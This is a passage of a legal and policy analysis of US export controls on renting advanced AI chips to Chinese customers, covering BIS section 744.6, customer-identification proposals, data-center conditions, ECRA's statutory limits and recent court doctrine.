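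In all three situations, the company must also know that the AI model "will be used" for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, a condition that BIS put in the introduction to the list. A US provider would not need a license on this basis to train a shopping assistant for a Shanghai retailer, but it would need one to train a model that it knew would analyze satellite images for the Chinese military's intelligence bureau.

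BIS limited the statement to training, in which a developer feeds large amounts of data into a model and uses optimization algorithms to improve it. Section 744.6 can still apply to running a finished model, because "support" includes any service that the provider knows may assist a listed end use.

Lawyers disagreed somewhat about what the guidance changed. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS's guidance documents were not regulations, but said they set new standards for knowledge and due diligence. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* went further and argued that the documents themselves gave exporters "knowledge" that could trigger license requirements. This seems too strong if it means that every provider now has knowledge about every Chinese customer, because a general warning does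 not show that a particular customer works for military intelligence. The warning does make it harder for a provider to explain why it ignored evidence that a customer did, and BIS told companies not to "self-blind".

BIS also wrote that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training AI models that could support these end uses, even if the US-person control does not bind the company and it has not violated the EAR. A foreign cloud company that depends on Nvidia chips has reason to take this seriously, because a listing could cut off its supply.

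### CSET's broad and narrow goals

In 2023, CSET published a two-part analysis of how far BIS could take the US-person controls. The first part considered the broad goal of stopping anyone in China from renting chips that meet 3A090 or 4A090. The second considered the narrow goal of stopping US cloud providers from supporting China's military, security and intelligence services with any computing, including on ordinary chips.

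For the broad goal, CSET suggested adding a prohibition to section 744.6. US persons would need a license to support the design, development, production, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of any item in or by China, if the support involved the use of a 3A090 or 4A090 item. CSET took the list of activities from the existing weapons prohibitions but replaced the weapons with "any item", so the type of chip would be the main limit on the control.

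This wording would probably cover a company in Beijing that rents H100s to train an AI model, because the company is developing software, which counts as an item. It is less clear whether it would cover a customer that rents the chips for a scientific calculation and takes away only the answer. The goal also concerned users located in China, so a Chinese company could have rented chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. The headquarters test in BIS's chip rules is designed to prevent this.

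CSET thought that BIS "arguably" had the authority to impose this control, but advised against it because it considered the control infeasible and expected adverse consequences. It expected US companies to bear most of the cost while foreign competitors could continue to sell, and said that providers lacked the customer information they would need to comply. CSET also warned that Chinese companies might reach similar total performance by buying or renting more chips that fall below the control thresholds. This last objection applies just as much to the controls on selling chips.

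CSET was more open to targeted measures against particular users. Section 744.6 already covered part of CSET's narrow goal, and the 2022 amendment authorized BIS to cover the rest. CSET gave the example of a data center in Indonesia owned by the French company OVHcloud. Section 744.6 does not apply if no US person takes part in the sale. An American employee who knows that the service supports nuclear weapons development in China already needs a license. BIS could require a license by new rule for services to other parts of the Chinese military, but a sale to a purely commercial customer would remain outside the narrow goal.

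It is hard to determine which Chinese companies are purely commercial. China's military-civil fusion strategy encourages private companies to cooperate with the armed forces, and CSET considered it nearly impossible to be confident that a Chinese company had no military role. This makes the narrow goal hard to enforce. It is also the main argument for the broad one, because a ban on all users in China would not require providers to distinguish commercial users from military ones. Allied governments might also disagree with Washington about which companies assist the Chinese military or police.

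### Ways around the control

Serving customers through a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary does not take a US provider's whole business outside section 744.6. The subsidiary's American employees, managers and directors remain covered, and the parent company may be too if its own engineers keep the service running and it knows that their work may assist a listed end user. Section 744.6 therefore applies least to a subsidiary that runs its own data centers and makes its own sales with local staff. In China, the major US providers work through local operating partners, as Chinese regulations require, and CSET found it difficult to determine how far US jurisdiction extended there.

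Foreign providers can avoid the control more easily by taking Americans off the sales and support teams for a sensitive customer, and CSET expected a stricter control to encourage this. Reassigning a few employees is easy for a large company, and the customer still gets the same chips. A company organized in the United States cannot avoid the control this way because the company itself is a US person. The control could therefore shift a contract from an American provider to a foreign one without reducing the customer's computing power.

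In its controls on support for chip factories, BIS exempted individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in countries with strong export control cooperation, unless a company based in Macau or a D:5 country holds a majority stake in the employer. The exemption protects Americans' jobs, but a similar one for cloud computing would allow a French provider to keep its American staff on a contract with a Chinese customer.

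Enforcement is also difficult because liability depends on knowledge that providers have no general duty to gather. CSET pointed out that the EAR's due diligence requirements do not apply to cloud services because they concern exports of items. If BIS imposed a new US-person control, a provider would be liable only if BIS later discovered that the provider had known about the prohibited service. Providers that ask their customers few questions are less likely to have that knowledge.

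BIS could reduce this problem within section 744.6. For work on chip factories, it already expects US persons to review public information, market data and end-use statements. It could set similar expectations for cloud providers, but they would be of limited use without reliable information about who holds each account. CSET therefore considered customer identification rules necessary to achieve either of its goals.

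Other governments cannot easily close the remaining gaps. According to CSET, no other country had controls equivalent to those on US persons in 2023, and creating them would require a massive overhaul of allies' export control powers. Even a government that agreed with the United States about a particular Chinese customer might be unable to stop its own citizens from serving that customer.

### Where the control works better than a chip rule

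These weaknesses are most serious for a ban on all Chinese customers. When the customer is a known weapons program or intelligence agency, a US-person control can cover cases that a control on chip exports cannot. It applies to a data center in Virginia, where the customer can use the chips without anyone exporting them. It also covers chips too weak to fall under 3A090, chips that a provider bought before October 2022, and foreign chips not subject to the EAR.

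Section 744.6 sets no minimum amount of computing, whereas the November 2026 rule applies only above a threshold equal to about 760 H100s. A US provider would need a license under section 744.6 to rent even 50 H100s to a customer it knew was a Chinese military intelligence unit.

The obligation also continues for as long as the service does. If a provider learns in the second year of a three-year contract that its customer, an engineering company, is designing missiles for the Chinese military, it cannot continue the service without a license, even if its chips arrived lawfully years earlier and have not moved since.

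Because BIS can aim the control at particular uses and users, providers can keep their ordinary commercial customers, and the control costs US industry less than a general ban would. But it does little to limit China's overall access to computing power, because most companies that rent chips to train AI models have no known connection to a listed end use.

In Cases A to D, the customer's Chinese headquarters therefore does not by itself trigger a license requirement under section 744.6. In Case A, the US provider in Virginia needs a license only if it knows that its service may assist a listed weapons activity or a military-intelligence end use or end user. The same applies in Case B if the US provider runs the Malaysian data center directly or through a branch. If a separate subsidiary runs it, the control covers the subsidiary's American staff and any support the parent itself provides.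 In Case C, the Singapore-owned provider can serve even a military intelligence agency without a license under section 744.6, as long as no US person takes part. In Case D, dividing the rental into small amounts makes no legal difference, since section 744.6 has no minimum, but any provider is less likely to learn what the whole group is doing.

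## Rules that make providers identify remote customers

A provider that does not know who is renting its chips usually lacks the knowledge that would make it liable under section 744.6. To address this, the US government has proposed using emergency powers, which are separate from export controls, to make cloud companies identify their customers, much as banks must. It has also demanded information about remote users from companies that want permission to export or receive advanced chips.

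### Executive Order 13984 and the 2024 proposal

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, in response to hacking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant* (2024) explains that foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. Foreign resellers of American cloud services might not record who these customers are.

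The order rests mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President regulate many dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The Commerce Department could therefore regulate cloud services without first deciding whether they are exports. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the department to also require identity checks by foreign resellers and reports on foreign customers' AI training. On January 29, 2024, BIS proposed a single rule to carry out both orders and placed it outside the EAR.

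The proposal covered US persons that sell IaaS, including US resellers, but not their separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries. Like section 744.6, it would therefore not have covered the Singapore-owned provider in Case C. Its definition of IaaS covered free trials and proxy services.

Each provider would have had to write a customer identification program and collect at least the following from everyone who applied for an account:

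- name and address
- means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses used to reach or manage the account

BIS left out national identification numbers because it considered checking them too burdensome. Providers would have had to collect the same information about a customer's "beneficial owners", meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25 percent of it.

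Providers would have had to verify the information they collected only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. They could have chosen their own methods, with or without documents, as long as these let them form a "reasonable belief" about each person's true identity. A program would also have had to set out what the provider would do if verification failed, such as refusing the account, monitoring it or closing it. Providers would have kept the records for two years after an account was last used or closed. Every year they would have told the department how often they had been unable to verify a foreign customer.

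Foreign resellers needed programs that met the same standards. A US provider could not do business with a reseller that lacked one. It also had to give the department a copy of a reseller's program within ten days of a request. If evidence showed that a reseller was not following its program, the provider had 30 days to end the relationship.

### Reports on large training runs

Under the proposal's second main duty, a US provider would have had 15 days to report a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The report would have had to identify the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, estimate the number of computations in the training run, give its expected start and end dates, and name the chip model. It would also have had to describe how the trained weights would be protected and list serious security incidents from the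 previous four years.

In one example from BIS, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits. The investor must file a report if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model. In another example, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines it keeps in someone else's building. The company training the model must file the report, and the landlord does not have to.

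These reports would have given the department a record of who was training what on American clouds, but they had two weaknesses. BIS had not yet decided how large or capable a model had to be to trigger a report, and planned to announce the criteria later. The duty to report also depended on the provider knowing about the training, and BIS defined knowledge much as the EAR do. A provider that rented out bare machines and could not see its customer's software might know the customer's name but not that the customer was training a model.

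Neither duty would have stopped a Chinese company from renting chips. A provider that verified that a customer was an AI company in Beijing could have kept serving it. The department could have blocked or restricted accounts through "special measures", but only against foreign persons or jurisdictions it had linked to malicious cyber activity.

### Objections and current status

BIS received 21 comments on an earlier notice in 2021. Some commenters predicted that sophisticated hackers would get past identity checks, and others that foreign customers would move to foreign providers if the government could cut off their accounts. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, supported the goal of the 2024 proposal but argued that its measures would be ineffective, weaken American providers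 against their competitors and create new privacy risks. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, wrote of "fatal flaws" and also warned of harm to privacy.

The objection about effectiveness is stronger for hacking than for AI training. A hacker may need only one cheap server for a few days and can then abandon it. A company that needs hundreds of linked chips for weeks has to negotiate a contract and pay a large bill, so the provider has more reason to investigate the customer and more information to check.

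BIS based its cost estimates on ordinary accounts, assuming that collecting and verifying a customer's information would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. Twenty minutes is too little to work out who owns a complicated corporate group. BIS put the annual cost for the whole industry at between $77,880 and $71.5 million. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know how many telecommunications resellers also sold cloud services, so its estimates of the number of affected companies ranged from 25 to 1,837. It also assumed that each company would open 100 to 1,000 covered accounts a year, which seems low for the largest providers.

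BIS does not appear to have finalized the proposal, which has since lost part of its legal basis. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had instructed the Commerce Department to require training-run reports and reseller checks. The department could still use Executive Order 13984 to require US providers to verify foreign customers. In a March 2026 notice, the White House extended the national emergency underlying that order for another year and listed the order among the steps taken to address it. But the department would need another legal basis to require the training-run reports.

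### Identification in exchange for chips

A data center that wants American chips may accept conditions that the government would find hard to impose on it directly. BIS used this leverage in October 2024, when it extended its "validated end-user" program to data centers. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) lets exporters ship advanced chips to an approved data center without a separate license for each shipment. Data centers in any country where advanced chips require a license can apply, except those in Country Group D:5.

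An applicant must give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless a law forbids it or there are other exceptional circumstances. It must also explain how much computing power each kind of use requires, how it logs and monitors activity, and, if it is a cloud provider, how it controls tenants' identities and access. It must agree to on-site reviews by US officials. A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments then evaluates the application, including whether the host government has given assurances about the safe use of the technology.

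BIS can attach conditions to an approval. Its examples include denying access to people who work for entities or countries of concern, and not supplying them with computing power above set thresholds. Approved data centers report twice a year on their chips, their customers and what those customers use the computing power for. BIS can suspend or revoke the approval.

This gives BIS more information and more freedom to act than the 2024 proposal would have. The reports cover ordinary use as well as large training runs, and BIS can act on them without showing any connection to hacking. The program can also cover Case C, because a Singapore-owned provider must accept its terms to get the approval. But the program is optional. A data center can seek ordinary licenses instead, and BIS expected the rule to produce only ten applications. BIS also can't use the program to impose terms on a data center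 in Virginia, which can receive chips without an export.

BIS tried to extend its leverage to almost the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have required a license to send advanced chips to any foreign destination, with some exceptions, and updated the data center program. BIS would have judged applications by the destination, the amount of computing power and the security requirements that the recipient accepted. It could have used those requirements to set terms for remote users even in countries where chips had needed no license. BIS wanted a worldwide requirement partly because the press had reported that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy controlled chips.

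Compliance was due to begin on May 15, 2025, but BIS never enforced the rule. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS said it planned to rescind parts of the framework and issue a more streamlined one, then sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026. BIS withdrew that rule in March, and the rescission came only with the November 2026 rule.

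### The January 2026 conditions for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's most specific questions about remote users are in the January 2026 rule that made some chip exports to China and Macau possible. The rule covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance, with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An exporter that wants case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial must certify several things about the company receiving the chips and that company's customers.

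The exporter must submit a description of the recipient's procedures for screening remote users, which must exclude military and military-intelligence users, weapons programs and companies on the Entity List, among others. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended IaaS users that are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. This list of places omits some countries in D:5.

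If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter has to verify two further commitments. The recipient may not transfer model weights trained on the chips to a user not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS authorizes it. It also may not give a prohibited party remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. Without the second commitment, a military laboratory barred from the chips could have another company train a model on them and then use the model remotely.

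The list lets BIS investigate customers before it decides whether a cloud company can receive chips. No earlier rule had allowed it to do this for customers of a Chinese cloud company. Appearing on the list does not disqualify a customer. A cloud company in Shenzhen could disclose a hundred Chinese businesses and still receive its chips if BIS was satisfied with them.

However, the Chinese cloud company reports its customers to the exporter, which then reports them to BIS. An American chip company has little ability to check that list, and the cloud company has an obvious interest in omitting customers who might lead BIS to deny the application. The list also covers "intended" users at the time of the application, but cloud customers change. BIS set no schedule for updating the list, although the limit on transferring weights gives the cloud company some reason to disclose new customers.

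The conditions apply only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so they do not require a data center in Malaysia to identify its Chinese customers.

### The Cloud Security Act

Even a provider that suspects a customer is secretly Chinese may hesitate to tell the government. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole in Advanced AI Chip* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) states that current law generally prohibits companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government. This description fits the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which has exceptions, including for court orders, consent and emergencies. The provider's suspicion would not obviously fall under any of them.

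The *Cloud Security Act* (2026), which Gottheimer introduced in the House on June 30, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries to the Commerce Department. Its co-sponsor, Representative John Moolenaar, instead said that the bill would "require" cloud companies to verify their users' identities, according to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole in Advanced AI Chip* (2026). The bill's official title refers only to exceptions for notifying the government, which supports Gottheimer's account that reporting would be voluntary.

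Moolenaar's words are closer to a draft that Gottheimer's office prepared in January, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026). The draft would have ordered the Commerce Department to write regulations within 180 days requiring US providers to verify foreign customers and to notify intelligence and cybersecurity agencies if an entity associated with certain foreign adversaries was using their services. Like the 2024 proposal, it would have cut off customers only for malicious cyber activity.

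The June bill would remove a legal risk but would not require providers to look for misuse. Reporting a customer would also create a record of what the provider knew, making it hard to claim ignorance if the provider kept serving that customer and the service turned out to need a license. A company worried about liability might prefer to close the account without reporting it, and the customer could then try another provider.

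### Tracing a customer to its parent

BIS's headquarters test depends on a customer's parent company, while the 2024 proposal would require providers to identify the customer's individual owners. A provider that correctly identifies one can still misidentify the other.

Suppose that a recently registered Singapore company asks a Malaysian data center for 800 H100s, enough to exceed the threshold in the November 2026 rule. The provider might proceed as follows:

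1. It obtains the company's registration record, which confirms that the company exists and names its directors and shareholders. The only shareholder is a holding company in the Cayman Islands.
2. It asks for the holding company's shareholder register and a chart of the whole group, preferably certified by an outside lawyer or auditor, because public records may not show who owns a Cayman company.
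3. It follows the controlling stakes upward until it reaches a company that no other company controls. In this example, that company is listed in Hong Kong and incorporated in the Caymans, but its annual report gives its head office as Beijing. The Singapore company is therefore a restricted customer.
4. It compares the chart with other evidence, such as the bank account that pays the bill and the IP addresses from which administrators log in, and checks every name against the Entity List.
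5. It writes a duty to report ownership changes into the contract and repeats the check during the lease, since a Beijing company could buy a Singaporean customer halfway through.

A provider can easily get the third step wrong by checking only the place of incorporation. The step can also give odd results, because a founder who moves a company's management from Beijing to Singapore may take the company outside the headquarters test even if most of its engineers stay in Beijing.

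The table applies both tests to four possible owners of the Singapore company, assuming that its own headquarters really is in Singapore.

| Who owns the Singapore company | Individuals with at least 25 percent | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|
| A Beijing company with thousands of small shareholders | None | Restricted customer |
| A Chinese citizen living in Singapore, directly | The citizen | Not a restricted customer |
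| Five Beijing companies with 20 percent each, none in control | Possibly none | Unclear, because there may be no single parent |
| A local resident secretly acting for a Beijing company | The local resident | Appears unrestricted |

In the first row's case, the 2024 proposal would also have required the provider to identify anyone with substantial control. The provider might have identified a manager in Beijing, or only the subsidiary's director in Singapore. To apply the headquarters test, a provider needs to identify the customer's chain of parent companies as well as the people who control it.

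### Shell companies

The last row of the table is the hardest case. A provider can correctly confirm that the local resident exists, owns the shares and signed the contract, yet miss a private agreement to act for someone else. No company registry records such agreements, so better documents do not solve the problem.

A provider can learn more about a customer from its finances and behavior. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 800 H100s cost about $1.15 million for 30 days. If the customer has no employees, products or revenue, the provider can ask where that money came from. It can also demand audited accounts, talk to the engineers who will run the jobs and ask what they are building. A careful front company can prepare for this by hiring a small staff and borrowing from a bank in a third country, but that takes time and means more people know about the scheme.

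These checks are practical only for a few very large customers. They help little in Case D, where the group splits its rental into orders that may look too small to investigate. Twice-yearly reports to BIS from many data centers could reveal the pattern, but only if the subsidiaries appeared under names that BIS could connect.

Shell companies inside the United States were also a problem for the 2024 proposal. A Delaware company is a US person even if a Beijing company owns it, and the proposal did not generally require providers to verify American customers. The check on foreign beneficial owners would have caught some of these companies, but it might have missed one with an American manager and a parent whose shares were widely held.

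### Resellers and shared accounts

When a provider sells through a reseller, the reseller is its customer and may be the only company that knows who uses the chips. The provider can investigate the reseller thoroughly and still learn nothing about the user. The 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers to run their own identification programs, but the provider would still have depended on the reseller's honesty and competence. Each further layer of resale makes the information less reliable. A reseller also has commercial reasons to keep its customer list from a provider that could sell to the same customers directly.

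A provider could require resellers to name all users above a certain size, or bar resellers from renting out large clusters. The second approach is simpler because a customer that needs hundreds of chips can contract directly with the provider.

Account sharing can defeat identification even when the provider has verified the customer correctly. A Singaporean company might pass its login details to a partner in Shanghai, or it might run the partner's training job itself and send back the weights, in which case nobody in China logs in. The 2024 proposal covered transactions "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person, so it would have applied to both arrangements, but a provider would still have had to discover them.

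Technical evidence helps somewhat. Repeated logins from Shanghai are a warning sign, although a virtual private network can make them appear to come from Singapore. A provider can also tie access to particular people and devices, and watch for large data transfers at the end of a job. Closer monitoring would mean examining what customers run, which many would resist because their code and data are trade secrets.

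### Privacy law

Company names and ownership charts raise few privacy problems, but owners' names, contact details and often IP addresses are personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful reason for handling personal data and restricts sending it outside the EU. An American regulation does not by itself count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, so a European provider or reseller would need another lawful reason. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security took the view that its requirements were compatible with foreign privacy laws because those laws either did not protect the information or had an exemption that applied.

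Providers can more easily justify collecting customer data than giving it to a foreign government. A bank-style identity check helps the provider avoid fraud and bad debts, whereas regular reports to Washington on what each customer does serve the US government's interests. In the data center program, BIS excused applicants from submitting a customer list where a law prohibits it. In a country with strict confidentiality rules, BIS might then have to approve a data center without knowing its customers, or reject it because local law kept the applicant from naming them.

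The 2024 proposal might also have conflicted with American privacy law. A regulation cannot override a statute unless Congress has authorized it to. If the Stored Communications Act bars providers from volunteering customers' records, then to require those records in training-run reports, BIS would have had to fit the reports into one of the Act's exceptions or argue that IEEPA authorized it to override the Act.

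## What the Commerce Department may control without a new law

Identifying a customer helps only if the government can then block the sale. BIS wrote the regulations that leave most rentals uncontrolled and could rewrite them, but only within the limits of ECRA, the 2018 statute that authorizes them. ECRA very probably lets BIS attach conditions to exported chips, but it probably does not let BIS require licenses for computing time itself. The hardest questions concern computing inside the United States, where BIS would have to rely on its power over US persons.

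### The definitions and the grants of power

ECRA's definitions, in section 4801 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, are short.

| Term | Key wording | Introduced by |
|---|---|---|
| Item | "a commodity, software, or technology" | "means" |
| Export | "shipment or transmission" of an item out of the United States "in any manner"; release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States | "includes" |
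| Reexport | shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another; release of technology or source code to a foreign person abroad | "includes" |
| In-country transfer | "a change in the end-use or end user" within the same foreign country | "means" |
| Technology | information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item" | "includes" |

Drafters normally use "means" for a complete definition and "includes" for an incomplete one. Congress used "includes" for exports, so BIS has some room to recognize kinds beyond the two listed. It seems to have done so for spacecraft, since giving a foreign party control of one is neither a shipment nor a release of technology. BIS has no such room with items, because Congress used "means" and named three kinds. Congress also defined exports, reexports and transfers only "with respect to an item", and it did not define "commodity"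 or "service".

The two grants of power in section 4812 cover anyone's dealings in items and the listed activities of US persons. In section 4813, Congress also gave the Commerce Department sixteen general powers for carrying out the statute. The department can, for example, require licenses, attach conditions to them, and demand information from both US persons and foreigners. The last of the sixteen is a power to "undertake any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter", unless another law prohibits it.

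### The case that BIS could act now

A lawyer defending a new rule on IaaS would probably start with ECRA's purposes (50 U.S.C. § 4811). These include controlling items for use in military programs that could threaten the United States or its allies, and keeping the control system flexible enough to address new threats. A Chinese company that trains a model on 5,000 rented chips gets much the same model as one that uses 5,000 smuggled chips, so leaving out rentals undermines the chip controls.

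Under section 4812(c), the President must also apply the controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction". This makes it harder to argue that a lease should be controlled less strictly than a sale. But the clause applies only to transactions that already involve an export, reexport or in-country transfer.

BIS could also rely on the word "transmission", though the argument is weak. It would have to claim that computing power is itself a commodity that crosses the border, since cloud companies sell chip time by the hour much as utilities sell electricity by the kilowatt-hour. But when a customer in Shanghai rents a chip in Virginia, the computing happens in Virginia and only data reaches Shanghai. Data is an item only if it qualifies as software or technology. If computing capacity were a commodity, an hour of a consultant's time might be one too, and the definition of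 "item" would exclude very little.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a much stronger legal basis for imposing end-use conditions, because it can then regulate the chip without having to call the rental an export. Suppose BIS licenses a shipment of 5,000 chips to a Malaysian data center on condition that the data center does not rent them to restricted customers. Section 4813(a)(5) expressly allows conditions on licenses, including conditions that bind foreigners. BIS can also regulate chips that are already in Malaysia, through its power over in-country transfers. It called its November 2026 rule, which takes this approach, "a logical extension of existing controls".

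Even this approach has a weakness, because Section 4813 directs the department to list threatening end uses by reference to specific dangers: weapons proliferation, terrorism, hostile military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure. Training a commercial chatbot for a company in Beijing is not obviously any of these. But BIS wrote in the November rule that the same computing power can support weapons development and cyber-espionage, and its separate power to require licenses for controlled items does not depend on the list of end uses.

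Conditions on exports cannot cover Case A, where the chips never leave Virginia, so BIS would have to use its power over US persons. It could issue another public notice like the one it used for Chinese chip factories in 2022. Section 4813(e) limits such notices to activities that "may support" work on the weapons and projects listed in section 4813(d). The 2022 notice stretched "may support" to cover several steps, from the factory to the chip to the computer to the weapon. A notice on cloud computing would need fewer steps, because BIS stated in May 2025 that training AI models on advanced chips could enable weapons of mass destruction.

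This is probably the best existing basis for controlling rentals inside the United States. But almost any large computer may help someone design a weapon. If that possibility is enough to justify control, the list in section 4812 limits very little, even though Congress confined it to activities relating to "specific" weapons and projects. BIS could reduce the problem by limiting the notice to large clusters and to customers with some military connection, but it would then lose most of the coverage that made a notice attractive.

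The residual clause authorizes only actions necessary to carry out ECRA, so despite its broad wording, it supports BIS's other powers and does not give BIS a new subject to regulate. It could help justify requiring data centers that hold exported chips to keep records, especially when combined with the power to demand information. A rule requiring a license for every rental in Virginia would need authority from elsewhere in the statute.

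### The case that BIS needs a new law

The main objection is that Congress left services out of ECRA's definition of "item", although it mentioned them explicitly elsewhere. The Arms Export Control Act, which covers weapons and other military products, applies to "defense articles and defense services". Section 4813(d) of ECRA, the provision on US persons' support for weapons, refers to "the performance of services". A court would normally treat the omission as deliberate.

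The list of US-person activities also appears to be exhaustive. If the original entries had only been examples, the December 2022 amendment on foreign militaries and security services would have been unnecessary. The Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have read the list the same way, because when it proposed new controls on support for foreign militaries in 2024, it wrote that the amendment gave it the authority. CSET thought the amendment strengthened the argument for a control on all chip-based services to China. But an entry about specific military, security or intelligence services gives weak support for a ban on serving retailers and universities.

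BIS's past position also weakens its case. When Congress passed ECRA in 2018, BIS had treated computing capacity as a service outside the EAR for nine years, and Congress did not add services to the law's coverage. Challengers would argue that Congress knew of this position and accepted it.

That argument is good but not conclusive. BIS wrote the advisory opinions before ECRA existed, when it was keeping its regulations in force under emergency powers because an older export statute had lapsed. An agency may also use less than its full authority for years without losing the rest.

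Finally, Congress attached limits to ECRA's purposes. BIS may use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary. Congress also warned that unilateral controls are less effective on items that are widely available from foreign sources. A ban on American cloud sales could be less effective for this reason if Chinese customers moved to foreign providers. These provisions give critics good policy arguments, but they are too general to settle a court case about whether BIS has the power to control cloud computing.

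### Whether the pending bill is evidence of a gap

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It would give BIS power over foreigners' remote access to items under US jurisdiction. Opponents of a BIS rule could argue that Congress would not need the bill if BIS already had that power.

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act disagree about what it would change. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that BIS currently "has no authority to require a license" for remote access, according to Latham & Watkins. Representative Moolenaar said only that the bill "makes it clear" that export control law covers cloud computing. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, refers both to closing a gap in BIS's authorities and to clarifying them.

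Courts give little weight to what later legislators say about an earlier statute, and even less to a bill that has not become law. The structure of this bill is more informative than the speeches. It would add remote access to ECRA as a separate subject of control, next to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, which would achieve little if "export" already covered it. But Congress often legislates to settle a dispute about what existing law means, so the bill is modest evidence that BIS cannot require licenses for rentals themselves. It does not cast doubt on conditions on exported chips, which rest on powers that BIS has used for years.

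The evidence would be stronger if the bill failed. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled against the EPA partly because Congress had repeatedly refused to adopt a program similar to the one the agency tried to create by regulation. An earlier version of the remote access bill passed the House in September 2024 and stalled in the Senate. A challenger would cite two stalled bills, although they would not amount to a considered rejection by Congress.

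### The June 2026 order on AI models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department tried to use a broad reading of its existing authority to control a different kind of remote access. It told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license to give foreigners, wherever they were, access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

The department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice telling a particular company that it needs a license. Just Security notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the Anthropic letter: a regulation on military-intelligence end uses, and section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Controls under either ground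 still require an export, reexport or transfer.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that access to the model is an export. A person who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or source code, so the company has not released them. The government's best reply is that users could distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this to reverse-engineering source code from a finished program, which is also possible with enough work. Yet BIS does not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

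The government's position would be weaker still for rented chips, because a model's answers reveal something about the model, but a computing job's results reveal little about the chip. The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that individual answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. For a rented cluster, this theory would cover controlled output but not the rental itself.

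The episode appears to have produced no ruling on the merits. One customer sued on June 23. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department let listed organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order therefore does little to establish the government's legal position, but it shows that a large American company may comply at once with a doubtful reading of the law. A cloud provider that depends on licenses for its foreign data centers would have similar reasons not to contest such an order.

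### How a court would read ECRA

Until 2024, a court that found ECRA ambiguous would have accepted any reasonable interpretation by BIS. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which requires judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves. They may still give weight to an agency's view, particularly if the agency adopted it early and kept to it. BIS's long-standing view on services favors the challenger, and courts would give a sudden reversal little weight.

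*Loper Bright* still allows Congress to give an agency discretion by statute, and ECRA does so in several provisions, such as the one allowing license conditions "as appropriate". For example, a court would probably let BIS choose the threshold in an end-use control but decide for itself whether a rental is an export.

The government might argue that *Loper Bright* does not apply to ECRA. The Court based its decision on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them, and Congress exempted ECRA from the relevant part. This argument seems unlikely to restore the old deference, because the Court also relied on the much older principle that judges decide what the law means.

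A challenger would probably also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. The most relevant recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which struck down the tariffs President Trump had imposed under IEEPA. The government had collected more than $200 billion from them, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

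Six justices agreed that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them, but disagreed about why. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine and rejected any exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson considered the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary interpretation gave the same answer. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes the majority as sharply divided on this point. Justice Kavanaugh, one of the three dissenters, had written in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

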